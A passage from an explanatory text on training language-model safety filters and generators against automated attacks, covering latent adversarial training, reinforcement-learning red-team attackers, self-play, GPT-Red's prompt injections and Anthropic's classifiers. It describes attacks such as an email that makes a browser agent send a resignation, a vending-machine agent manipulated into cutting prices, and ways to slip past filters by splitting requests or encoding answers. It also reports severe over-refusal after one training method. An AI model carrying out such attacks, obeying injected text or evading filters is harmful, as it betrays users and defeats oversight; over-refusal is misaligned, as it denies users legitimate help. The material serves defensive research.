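For example, the medication filter gives a score of 0.71, or log-odds of about 0.90, to "If the tablets make you dizzy, leave them off until you feel well." Suppose that the log-odds change linearly near this sentence's activations, with a gradient of length 1.5, and that ε is 1. The most harmful δ points directly against the gradient and lowers the log-odds by 1.5. The score falls to 0.35, so a filter with a threshold of 0.5 misses the violation. Step 3 then trains the filter to keep the score high even with this δ added.

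A random change of the same size would move the score far less. If the activations have 1,024 dimensions, only about 1/32 of a typical random change lies along the gradient, so the score would move by about 0.01. Random changes can still be useful in training. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) adds them to layers where safety training had proved fragile, which avoids the computation needed for a search. Casper and colleagues also tested random changes, but generally found that searching for harmful ones gave a better balance between accuracy on ordinary data and robustness.

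### Activations that match no text

The attacker may find a δ that no text could produce. A model with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum input length can receive only finitely many texts, so only finitely many points in its activation space correspond to real inputs. The region within ε of any one of them contains infinitely many points, and nearly all of these match no text.

This mismatch also makes the method attractive. Casper and colleagues hope the method will catch failures whose triggers nobody has found, because the attacker can activate the faulty part of the model without knowing which words would do it. In the hash example, an attacker would not need to find the right input if a small change to the activations could switch on the same behaviour. But a real trigger may not lie within ε of any training example, and the model might use capacity to defend against situations that can't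 occur. To keep the search closer to realistic activations, Casper and colleagues limit each changed value to the range seen in the current batch of examples.

They tested the method on Redwood's own injury data, with the same DeBERTa model. They changed the activations at the third of 24 hidden layers and evaluated the filter on the human-written attacks from the original project. This improved the overall trade-off between ordinary accuracy and robustness by only about 1% more than a similar method that changes only the word embeddings, whereas the corresponding advantage for image classification was 68%. Such a small gain suggests that the method would not have fixed the original filter.

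### Pushing the model towards a particular failure

The attacker in the formula tries to make the answer wrong in any way it can. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives the attacker a specific goal. Each harmful request is paired with a refusal, y, and a harmful answer, ỹ. The attacker chooses δ to minimise L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ), which makes the harmful answer more likely, and the model then learns to refuse anyway. The attacker changes the activations at four layers, and only at the positions of the prompt.

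This trains the generator instead of a separate filter. For Llama-3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, the success rates of four classes of attack were:

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | With internal attacks added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another model revises the prompt | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| The attacker begins the model's answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| A gradient search adds text to the prompt | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
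| Many examples of compliance, plus a gradient search | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

The last column combines changes to deeper layers with changes to the word embeddings, so not all of the improvement comes from the deeper search. The model scored 61.3% on MMLU, a general knowledge test, compared with 63.9% after refusal training alone. The researchers could still find prompts by hand that got round the training.

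The main advantage is that training takes less computation. On Llama-2-7B, Sheshadri and colleagues compared their method with R2D2, which searches for attacks made of actual text. Their method matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure, while running the model over 700 times less often during training and using about 36 times less processor time.

They also removed backdoors, hidden phrases that make a model misbehave, without knowing the phrases. For one backdoor, the model's safety score with the phrase present rose from −12.9 to −8.7 after ordinary preference training and to 2.7 after training with internal attacks. Casper and colleagues had less consistent results with attacks that had no specific goal, and in some of their runs the training made a planted backdoor stronger.

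### Settings, cost and coverage

Both groups found the method hard to configure because it is sensitive to the value of ε and to which layers the attacker can change. Casper and colleagues note that there is no principled way to choose ε, and later work uses quite different values. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses an ε of 6.0 and 16 search steps, while *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses 2.0 and 8 steps to train models not to leak private data. A larger ε doesn't necessarily mean a stronger attack, since the typical size of the activations varies between models and layers.

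For filters, *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) makes both the defence and the attack in adversarial training more efficient. The defence trains a small intervention on the model's internal activations instead of training all the parameters. This intervention works best when it covers a stretch of positions at the end of the text and avoids the last layers. The attack runs its search on a reduced copy of the model that keeps only the most important neurons. The tests covered classifiers built from language models but not open-ended generation.

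Another line of work reduces the need for harmful examples. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) reports that earlier methods used 150,000 to 200,000 harmless examples and 500 to 4,500 harmful ones. Its method replaces these examples with 66 statements about personality traits. The attacker pushes the model to agree with undesirable statements, and training teaches the model to keep disagreeing. The training data mention no specific harms, so the model has not trained on any of the kinds of harmful request in the tests.

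Searching around known examples is limited by the choice of examples. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) points out that adversarially trained models still fail when someone puts a harmful request in the past tense or translates it into another language. The paper attributes this to small, fixed training sets that cover too little of the variety of natural language. It instead runs adversarial training on a wider range of harmful prompts supplied by a generative model.

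## Training an attacker model by reinforcement learning

Developers can also train a language model to write the attacks. An attacker model can produce far more prompts than a team of contractors. Because it writes actual text, a real input can cause every failure it finds, whereas a search over activations may find failures that no real input can cause.

One training step works as follows:

1. The attacker writes a prompt.
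2. The target, which is the model under test, answers it.
3. A judge, usually a safety filter, scores the answer.
4. The score becomes the attacker's reward, and reinforcement learning makes prompts with high rewards more likely.

The score-function estimator uses only the reward and the attacker's probabilities, so the gradient doesn't have to pass through the target or the judge.

Suppose the target is the medication assistant, and the attacker writes as a patient whose blood pressure has been normal for months. If the assistant replies "You can give these tablets up now that your blood pressure is normal", the filter's score of 0.93 becomes the reward. The filter's mistakes also affect the reward. "Most people find they can manage without it after a while" scores only 0.22, although the pharmacist rejects it too, and the acceptable warning about a swollen face scores 0.64. This attacker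 will rarely search for violations that the filter misses. To find those, a developer needs a better judge, such as the pharmacist or a larger model.

### Staying close to natural text

An attacker that maximises the score alone may drift into gibberish that happens to trigger high scores. The usual remedy, which Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, take as their starting point, is a penalty for moving away from a pretrained language model. Write a(x) for the probability that the attacker writes prompt x, and a₀(x) for the pretrained model's probability of writing it. The attacker then maximises

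E[R(y)] − β E[log(a(x) / a₀(x))],

where R(y) is the judge's score for the target's answer. The second expectation is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the attacker and the pretrained model, and β sets its weight.

The best attacker under this objective writes each prompt with probability proportional to a₀(x)e^(r(x)/β), where r(x) is the prompt's average reward. If the pretrained model writes two prompts equally often, and their average rewards are 0.9 and 0.8, the best attacker writes the first about 2.7 times as often as the second when β is 0.1. When β is 0.01, it writes the first about 22,000 times as often, so the second almost never appears although it works nearly as well. Raising β to 1 keeps both, but the attacker then writes the first only about 2.5 times as often as a prompt that never works and that the pretrained model writes equally often.

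### Collapse onto a few attacks

Attackers often collapse onto a few prompts, because once training finds some that work, it reinforces them, and the attacker stops trying others that might work equally well. The developer then tests the target against a narrow set of attacks and may conclude that the target is safer than it is. Hong and colleagues note that raising β restores some variety but makes the attacks much less effective, since it keeps the attacker close to a model that was never good at attacking.

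They added two kinds of bonus to the objective:

E[R(y) − β log(a(x) / a₀(x)) − η log a(x) + Σᵢ μᵢBᵢ(x)].

The term −η log a(x) is an entropy bonus, which rewards prompts that the attacker seldom writes. Even with this bonus, the attacker can alternate between a few very different prompts and miss most of the others, so the terms Bᵢ(x) add novelty bonuses that compare each prompt with every earlier one. One bonus falls when a prompt repeats word sequences from earlier prompts, and the other falls when its meaning is similar to theirs. The weights η and μᵢ control the size of the bonuses.

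In a test on GPT-2, a small language model, the attacker added a few words to the start of a film review to make the target continue with toxic text. The attacker trained with bonuses caused about as many toxic continuations as one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, and its prompts were much more varied. Another method, which rewarded variety in the target's answers, produced less varied prompts. On instruction-following tasks, the bonuses also increased the number of successful attacks.

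A novelty bonus has to compete with the reward, and Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, found the balance hard to set. They trained the attacker to write each prompt with probability proportional to a reward S(x). If three prompts had rewards of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 and there were no others, the attacker should write them 45%, 40% and 15% of the time. Their reward was

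S(x) = T(x)^(1/β) · a₀(x)^(1/γ),

where T(x) is the judge's probability that the target's answer is toxic (a geometric mean over several answers). The constants β and γ determine how strongly the attacker favours toxic answers and natural prompts. Training minimises

(log Z + log a(x) − log S(x))²,

where Z is a constant that the method learns along with the attacker. The loss is zero for every prompt exactly when a(x) = S(x)/Z. This target has nearly the same form as the optimum of the ordinary objective, so the main change is in how training approaches it. The attacker can keep learning from a store of earlier prompts, including ones it would no longer write.

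The method was still sensitive to β and γ. In one example, three grammatical prompts all had toxicity scores close to the maximum, but their log-probabilities under the pretrained model were −26, −83 and −88. With γ at 1, the naturalness term alone would give the first more than 10²⁴ times the weight of the second. Lee and colleagues therefore collected all the prompts that met minimum scores for toxicity and naturalness, and trained a fresh copy of the pretrained model to imitate them, weighting each prompt equally. This took under 5% of the training time. The resulting attacks were more varied and effective than those of the other methods tested, and many worked on models the attacker had never trained against.

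*Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek and colleagues, 2026) reports that training a model to sample in proportion to reward is itself notorious for instability and collapse, and that noisy rewards make both worse. Its method compares prompts in pairs, where the difference in log a(x) should equal the difference in log S(x). Z cancels in this comparison, so the method doesn't have to estimate it.

Another approach is to give the attacker varied goals instead of relying on it to find variety itself. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* observes that automated attackers often repeated known strategies or produced novel attacks that didn't work. In the research it describes, a language model first brainstorms these goals. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) points out that no single grader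 covers everything an attacker might try to make an assistant do, so it describes generating the rewards automatically too.

### Searching among likely prompts

Ziegler and colleagues let contractors write text that the generator would almost never produce. Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ASTPrompter*, took the opposite approach and looked for failures that could arise in ordinary use. They adapted adaptive stress testing, which engineers use to find likely failures of self-driving cars and other systems. The attacker's reward combines three quantities:

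- how unsafe the target's reply is;
- how unsafe the attacker's text and the reply are together, since two harmless sentences can be harmful in combination;
- the average log-probability per token that the target itself gives to the attacker's text.

The third term uses the target's own probabilities, unlike the earlier penalty, which uses the attacker's starting point. At each turn of a conversation, the attacker writes two continuations, and training makes it more likely to produce the one with the higher reward.

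The conversations began with harmless Reddit posts, and both attacker and target started as copies of Llama-3.1-8B. Over three turns, 39.0% of the target's replies were unsafe, compared with 7.4% for the best alternative and 2.6% for an untrained attacker. The attacks were only slightly less natural than the untrained attacker's text. The target typically assigned each token a probability of about 2.6% in the attacks and 4.7% in the untrained attacker's text.

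Giving more weight to success made the attacks less likely to occur naturally. Yet within each method's output, the more likely texts tended to succeed more often, so ignoring likelihood may be a mistake even when only success matters. The targets were base models without safety training, which are much easier to provoke than a finished assistant. Llama Guard supplied both the training reward and the final measurement, so some of the gain may come from the attacker exploiting Llama Guard's errors.

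### Training attacker and defender together

An attacker that trains against a fixed target can keep exploiting one weakness. In self-play, the target, usually called the defender, trains at the same time and learns to resist each attack, so the attacker has to find new ones.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, built a system called Self-RedTeam in which one language model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker receives a harmful or harmless request and rewrites it. The attacker earns points if the defender gives a harmful answer or refuses a harmless request, and the defender loses the same number of points, so this part of the game is zero-sum. A further reward encourages the attacker to keep the intent of the original request, since it could otherwise win by disguising harmful requests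 as harmless ones or the reverse.

The paper proves that in a simplified version of the game, the defender responds safely to every possible prompt at a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. In this version, an unsafe response scores −1 for the defender, a safe one scores between 0 and 1, and a refusal scores 0.

Suppose, for contradiction, that the defender gives an unsafe response to some prompt at an equilibrium. The attacker could send that prompt every time and limit the defender's score to −1. The attacker can't gain by switching strategies at an equilibrium, so the defender's score must already be −1. But the defender could raise its score to 0 by refusing everything, so this isn't an equilibrium.

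The theorem's guarantee of safety means only that the judge accepts the defender's responses, and a defender that refuses everything can satisfy it. The proof also assumes that the defender gives one fixed response to each prompt, whereas real models usually sample their responses. If the sampled responses to a prompt score 1 nine times in ten and −1 the tenth time, they average 0.8, so the proof doesn't rule out this behaviour even though it is unsafe 10% of the time.

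Liu and colleagues also state that the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will reach an equilibrium. Training can cycle instead, as when the defender learns to block one tactic, the attacker switches to another, and the defender loses the ability to block the first while learning to block the second. Their experiments ran for 200 training steps, and the rewards they used include terms for format and intent that aren't part of the zero-sum game.

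Experiments on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model compared self-play with training on a fixed set of attacks. Both methods also included training on ordinary conversations to preserve the model's usefulness.

| Test | Original | Fixed attacks | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers to WildJailbreak attacks | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| Harmful answers to WildGuardTest attacks | 16.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
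| Compliance with harmless XSTest prompts | 95.6% | 96.9% | 96.3% |

The improvement was smaller against an attacker that plans over several turns of conversation, whose success rate fell from 76% to 66%. On Llama-3.1-8B, self-play reduced harmful answers but lowered the model's win rate on a test of general helpfulness from 24.7% to 21.4%. Self-play took 44–48% longer than training on fixed attacks when neither method used the ordinary conversations.

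Liu and colleagues also applied Sheshadri and colleagues' latent adversarial training to Llama-3.1-8B. It removed nearly all harmful answers, but compliance with harmless XSTest prompts fell from 92.4% to 0.4%. After self-play, compliance was about 95%. The low rates of harmful behaviour from latent training may therefore come with severe over-refusal, at least in this set-up.

Self-play also produced more varied attacks. When the researchers trained only the attacker, 86.3% of its attacks used a single tactic, whereas no tactic accounted for more than 30% with self-play. To test whether the model had learned to exploit the judge instead of becoming safer, they also trained a defender with Qwen3Guard as the judge and evaluated it with WildGuard, the original judge. It scored better than the defender trained with WildGuard on 8 of 11 safety measures, which makes it less likely that the model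 had merely learned to exploit the judge.

### OpenAI's browser attacker and GPT-Red

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker for the company's Atlas browser, in which an AI agent reads web pages and acts for the user. The attacker looked for prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that the agent reads. It could test a draft attack in a simulator, see the agent's actions and full reasoning, including reasoning hidden from outsiders, and then revise the attack. In one case, an email caused the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead of writing an out-of-office reply. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on the attacks and released it to all Atlas users, but published no success rates. The company said that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved.

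GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, applies the same idea on a much larger scale. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) started from GPT-5.5 and used about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on a production model. They built the training environments from ordinary tasks such as browsing, answering email and writing code. In each environment, the attacker may change one thing a real outsider could control, such as a web page or an email. It can test drafts on the defender before submitting a final attack. An attack that breaks the limits receives no reward. The defender is rewarded for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task.

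In early runs with a single defender, GPT-Red often settled on a narrow class of attacks, so the researchers trained it against many defenders with different weaknesses. In one experiment with nine defenders, attacks that beat one often failed against the others, which suggests that GPT-Red had learned to probe each defender separately.

OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), compares the model with human red teamers on a copy of a public prompt-injection contest. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and the humans in 13%, both against GPT-5.1. Some of this lead comes from being able to test drafts on the defender. GPT-5.5, without any attack training, roughly matched the humans with a single attempt and did better once it could query the defender. Wallace and colleagues warn that the result doesn't show that GPT-Red is better than people in general, because people may find kinds of attack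 that it misses. GPT-Red also succeeded against a real AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, had the machine order a new item to sell at the same price, and cancelled another customer's order.

OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. The resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, which are attacks in the message to the model that try to override higher-priority instructions. Attacks hidden in outside material were harder to resist. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of these attacks and tested it on the stronger half. In other tests, they held out whole datasets and all coding tasks. The model resisted more than half of the attacks in each test and 89% in the best one. Errors in the automatic grading may account for some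 of the failures, but the 0.05% figure is still a poor estimate of how often a new kind of attack would succeed.

A model can also appear robust because it refuses too much. OpenAI says it checked for this with general capability tests and over-refusal tasks, and that normal capabilities were unaffected. The announcement gives no figures for these checks, so readers can't judge how much refusals increased, if at all. All the results for GPT-Red and GPT-5.6 come from OpenAI.

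These results also concern robustness that OpenAI trained into the generator, and don't show how well a separate filter would do after training on the same attacks. GPT-Red had less training on images, multi-turn conversations, and attempts to obtain forbidden content, the last of which many output filters are meant to catch.

### Attacks on agents that use tools

GPT-Red changes one part of an existing task, whereas *AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) lets the attacker write the whole task: the user's request, the descriptions of the available tools and the information the tools return. This covers more kinds of attack, including misleading tool descriptions and false information in tool results. An untrained attacker rarely produces a coherent task, so the researchers first trained it on about 20,000 examples, half of them harmless.

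The defender attempts each task several times. A judge gives each attempt +1 or −1 for safety and +1 or −1 for completing the legitimate part of the request. If the request is partly harmful, refusing all of it scores 0 and completing only the legitimate part scores 2. If the request is entirely harmful, a safe refusal scores 2. The attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's average score.

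This reward can encourage tasks that teach the defender nothing. If every attempt scores −2, the attacker gets the maximum reward of 2, but the defender's group of attempts is silent and GRPO has no differences to learn from. Wang and colleagues therefore weight each task by the spread of the defender's scores:

w = 1 + λ(σ − σ̄) / D,

where σ is the standard deviation for that task, σ̄ is the average over the tasks written from the same starting material, and D is the largest distance of any of those tasks from the average. Here λ controls the strength of the weighting. With λ at 0.5 and standard deviations of 0, 1 and 2, the weights are 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The same weights apply to both models' updates, so the attacker learns less from hopeless tasks and more from those that the defender sometimes gets right.

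Wang and colleagues tested the method on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model:

| Test | Original | Fixed attacker | Both train, no weights | Both train, with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, Agent-SafetyBench | 49.1% | 31.0% | 22.9% | 17.8% |
| Successful attacks, MCP Security Bench | 60.4% | 38.6% | 32.9% | 31.3% |
| Accuracy on ordinary tasks, ALFWorld | 30.3% | 30.9% | 36.7% | 43.7% |
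| Accuracy on ordinary tasks, ToolHop | 21.8% | 39.4% | 40.1% | 48.0% |

The fixed attacker also wrote new tasks throughout training, so the gain in the next column comes from updating the attacker and not just from fresh attacks. The improvement on ordinary tasks suggests that the defender didn't become safer by refusing to act, although results on a third test, which involved choosing and calling functions, barely changed.

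The trained attacker also became more effective against models it had not trained against. Its success rate rose from 43.7% to 80.7% on Llama-3.3-70B, and from 12.3% to 22.5% on GPT-5. It succeeded 92.6% of the time against the original Qwen3 model, and still succeeded 49.8% of the time against the final defender, which had trained against this attacker.

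## Retraining the filter on the failures found

After a search finds failures, a developer can retrain the filter on them. Redwood Research paid people to write and label its examples. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses language models for most of this work in its Constitutional Classifiers, so it can retrain a filter without collecting new data by hand. In early experiments, Sharma and colleagues tried training the generator on the failures instead, but what it learned did not transfer reliably, for example from ordinary text to code.

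### From written rules to training data

Anthropic calls the written rules used to generate the training data a "constitution". In the chemical-weapons version, restricted categories include acquiring and purifying controlled chemicals, while permitted ones include high-school chemistry and lists of common medications. Sharma and colleagues consider the permitted categories essential for limiting over-refusal. Without them, a filter could learn to flag anything that mentions chemicals.

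The rules become training data in four steps:

1. A language model without safety training writes prompts that cover the categories, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any accidental refusals.
2. Augmentation produces more versions of each example by translating it, paraphrasing it or wrapping it in a known jailbreak technique. Each new version keeps the original's label.
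3. For automated red teaming, a model receives descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and writes new attacks, including long ones and ones that run over several turns. The researchers prompt this attacker and do not train it by reinforcement learning.
4. The researchers fine-tune one filter for prompts and another for answers, adding a pool of ordinary harmless text to reduce false positives.

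The answer filter doesn't receive the prompt, so it could miss an answer written in a code set up in the prompt. The researchers therefore train the prompt filter to block attempts to set up such a code.

When someone finds a new way round the filters, the developer can add a category or a type of augmentation, generate fresh examples and retrain them. Robustness improved when the researchers used more training examples, more varied augmentations or larger filter models.

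### Stopping an answer midway

The answer filter needs a useful score after every token so that it can stop an answer before it is finished. But each training example has only one label, for the whole answer, so the loss compares every score with that label.

Let c be 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 otherwise, and let sₖ be the filter's score after the first k of n tokens. The loss is

λL₀ + Σₖ [−c log sₖ − (1 − c) log(1 − sₖ)],

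where L₀ is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token and λ sets its weight. The L₀ term keeps the filter close to a working language model. The sum penalises low scores at every position of a harmful answer and high scores at every position of a harmless one.

For a given opening, the score that minimises the sum is the share of answers with that opening that are harmful. Suppose 20% of training answers that begin "You can" encourage the patient to stop treatment, as do 95% of those that begin "You can give these tablets up". The best scores are 0.20 and 0.95. A filter with a threshold of 0.8 lets the answer start but cuts it off at "up", before the model has given its reason.

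The loss above doesn't account for the cut being permanent. The score might have fallen again if the answer had continued "only if your doctor agrees", but the patient never sees those words. Sharma and colleagues found that the filter performed better when they replaced each score in training with the highest score so far. A mistaken peak in a harmless answer then adds to the loss at every later position. However, the gradient for each position passes only through the token with the highest score so far, which can make training unstable. They therefore began with the separate scores and shifted gradually to the running maximum over the first three-quarters of training.

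### The prototype and the deployable version

The two best-known results from the 2025 paper come from different systems. Human testers attacked a prototype that was far too strict for general use, refusing about 44% of traffic on Anthropic's Claude.ai website. The other result comes from automated tests of a later, deployable version.

To test the prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It offered up to $15,000 per report, and about 183 people actively took part. From usage logs, the researchers estimated that the testers spent 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), so the paper's summary gives the effort as over 3,000 hours.

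An answer counted as a success if it had at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer. None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, although nine succeeded on more than six. When the researchers required about as much detail as the unprotected model gave, no report succeeded on more than five.

These counts may overstate the harm, because many of the best reports exploited the automatic grader by getting very long answers or rewording a question until it was nearly innocent. The counts could also understate what a determined attacker might achieve, because the testers were paid for answers with half the detail and had little reason to push further. Retraining the filter would not have fixed the software error behind one report that first looked like a universal jailbreak. The error let the system send up to 128 more tokens after the filter had flagged an answer.

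On a random tenth of the testers' queries, the generator's own safety training made little difference. Attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a model without safety training and 14% against one with it. Adding the prompt filter reduced the success rate to 2%, and using both filters reduced it to 0.5%.

To build the deployable version, Sharma and colleagues used a smaller model for the filters, added many more permitted categories and limited the rules to chemical weapons. They also chose the two thresholds together to catch the most jailbreaks while keeping false positives under fixed limits. One limit was 0.5 percentage points of additional refusals on a set of real multi-turn conversations.

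This version refused over 95% of held-out jailbreak attempts. It also refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations, but that figure comes from a sample of 5,000, so it represents only about 19 refusals. The increase was larger for questions about chemistry. The 5,681 held-out attempts included some new techniques and some designed to beat filtered systems. However, the researchers prepared these attacks in advance, while a human tester could have studied the filter's responses and adapted.

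### Judging the whole exchange

Later human testing found weaknesses in the separate filters, and Cunningham and colleagues describe two classes of attack. Some attackers split a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces for the generator to put back together. Others had the generator disguise its answer to look harmless to a filter that couldn't see the prompt.

Both kinds of attack also make the generator less capable. On a test of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, but 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. The gap between the two attacks worried the researchers, because it suggested that attackers could find methods that reduce capability even less.

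The researchers' remedy was an exchange filter, which reads the answer together with the prompt. Suppose a patient agrees with the medication assistant that "watering the plants" will mean taking the tablets. If the assistant then says "You can stop watering the plants now", the answer is harmless by itself, and a filter can recognise the violation only if it has seen the agreement. The researchers didn't need a new training method, because the existing prompt filter worked well when they also showed it the answer.

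The exchange filter used 50% more compute than the separate filters, so the researchers put a smaller filter in front of it. The small filter used about a third as much compute as the large one. It checked all traffic and passed about 10% to the large filter. Together, the two filters used about 1/3 + 1/10, or 43%, of the compute needed to run the large filter on everything, and the small filter accounted for 77% of that. Saving much more would require a first stage that uses even less compute, which the final system has.

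| System | Relative computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer filters | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange filter | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small filter, then large filter | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and filter together | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

A serious vulnerability is an attack that answers more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the exchange filter cut successful jailbreaking attempts by more than half. The ranking of the systems is plausible, but the vulnerability counts are too small to establish it on their own. At the rate for separate filters, testers would have found about four vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries,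 and they would find two or fewer about one time in five by chance. For the final system, the corresponding chance of finding at most one is about 12%.

Cunningham and colleagues compare their final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025. But the separate filters refused only 0.073% in the researchers' own comparison, so most of the drop must have come from something other than the new design. The advertised 40-fold reduction in computation is relative to the exchange filter, which uses the most computation of the four systems. The reduction is still large relative to the separate filters, at about 29-fold.

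### Probes on the generator's activations

The final system uses less compute because its first stage is a linear probe. The generator has already computed its activations while writing, so the probe only has to multiply them by learned weights and add the results. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that this takes about 377,000 operations per token for one open model with 27 billion parameters. A separate filter with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

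The probe needs a different loss from the one used in 2025. Suppose two answers begin with the same harmless sentence, and then one becomes harmful and the other doesn't. A loss that weights all positions equally pushes the score for the shared sentence towards 0.5, although nothing in it is harmful. The new loss gives position k a weight proportional to

exp(zₖ/τ),

where zₖ is the probe's log-odds of harm, averaged over the latest 16 tokens, and τ controls how sharply the weights differ. In the experiments τ was 1. If the log-odds are −4 in the shared sentence and +4 in the harmful part, each harmful position counts about 3,000 times as much as each earlier one. The probe can then treat the opening as harmless at almost no cost.

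In a harmless answer, the same weighting concentrates the loss on the position where the probe is most confident of harm. This suits a system in which a single false alarm cuts off the rest of the answer. Averaging over 16 tokens prevents one odd token from triggering the filter. Using both changes worked better than either alone.

On recorded attacks, the best probe nearly matched a separate filter fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, although the probe flagged more benign scientific requests. Combining the two worked better than using either alone, because their errors overlapped less than those of two separate filters. The researchers tuned the combination on the same attacks they used to test it, which could exaggerate the gain, but weighting the two equally worked nearly as well.

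In the final system, the probe reads every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to the separate filter. The system then combines their log-odds, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the filter. The 0.05% figure comes from a shadow deployment that Anthropic ran on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025. A shadow deployment measures what a filter would flag without letting it act on users' requests.

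Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system. They found one serious vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak. In the previous system, a small exchange filter passed suspicious traffic to a larger one. The official programme had also found no universal jailbreak at full detail in that system, but experts outside the programme found some with considerable effort and automated tools, so the result for the final system depends partly on who tested it. The basic design doesn't seem unique to Anthropic, since *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) notes that Google DeepMind independently published a very similar one in the same month.

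### Training against a writer of hard cases

Anthropic's published methods produce attacks from descriptions of known techniques. A developer can also train a second model to produce examples that the current filter gets wrong. This resembles self-play between an attacker and a generator, except that the filter is the defender and the second model must label each example.

Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, used this approach to train DuoGuard, a small filter for English, French, German and Spanish. They began with about 2 million labelled texts from public datasets, 81% of them in English. Each round works as follows:

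1. The writer takes a labelled text and writes eight new versions in a chosen language, trying to keep the label true.
2. The filter classifies each version.
3. The researchers add the misclassified versions to the training data and retrain the filter from scratch.
4. The writer trains on pairs of versions, learning to prefer those that fooled the filter to those that didn't.

In the mathematical version of the game, the writer's reward for a text x with label v is −log q(v | x), where q(v | x) is the filter's probability for that label. If the filter gives a real violation a 90% probability of being one, the writer earns 0.11. If the filter gives it 10%, the writer earns 2.30. Let w(x) be the writer's probability of producing x and w₀(x) its probability before training. The filter minimises, and the writer maximises,

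E[−log q(v | x)] − β KL(w ‖ w₀),

where the last term is the same Kullback–Leibler penalty that developers use for attacker models, with weight β.

Deng and colleagues prove that this game has a Nash equilibrium and that alternating updates converge to it. In their proof, the writer's best response to a filter gives each text a probability proportional to w₀(x) q(v | x)^(−1/β). The filter's best response is to predict the true proportions of the labels each text receives. If β is large enough, each round of responses shrinks the distance between any two starting points by at least a fixed factor, so repeated rounds converge to the same point from any start.

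The theorem assumes that there are finitely many texts, that each has at least some minimum probability α of appearing, and that the filter gives every label at least some minimum probability γ. It also assumes that the writer and the filter each find their exact best response, which real training only approximates. The theorem's filter responds to the writer's current output, while DuoGuard's learns from an accumulated dataset.

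The requirement on β is even more restrictive. For the proof to hold, β must be greater than about 4/(αγ). With N possible texts, α can be at most 1/N, and with two labels γ can be at most 1/2, so β must exceed about 8N, or 8 million for a million possible texts. At that value, if the filter gives the correct label a probability of 1% on one text and 99% on another, the writer would raise the odds of producing the first rather than the second by less than one part in a million from where they started. The proof thus guarantees convergence only when the writer hardly adapts to the filter. Training may still converge with a smaller β, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

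Convergence would not make the filter accurate either. If three-quarters of the copies of a text are labelled "violation", the filter's best response is to score the text 0.75, regardless of how a pharmacist would judge it.

DuoGuard's practical results are better supported. The version with 0.5 billion parameters averaged an F1 of 74.9 on six English tests, compared with 63.4 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3. But Llama Guard 3 did better on XSTest and on OpenAI's moderation data, while DuoGuard did clearly better on ToxicChat and BeaverTails, whose training sets were among its own sources. Deng and colleagues removed any overlap with the test examples, but a filter still benefits from learning how a particular dataset's labellers judge examples.

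The relevant baseline for judging what the writer added is the same filter trained only on the original data, rather than other filters. After one round with the writer, the filter improved substantially over this baseline in the three languages other than English, especially Spanish and German. Only 13% of the writer's examples were in English, so this round added a lot of text in the languages that had been scarce. Some of the improvement probably came from having more examples in those languages, regardless of how difficult the examples were.

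### How wrong labels enter the loop

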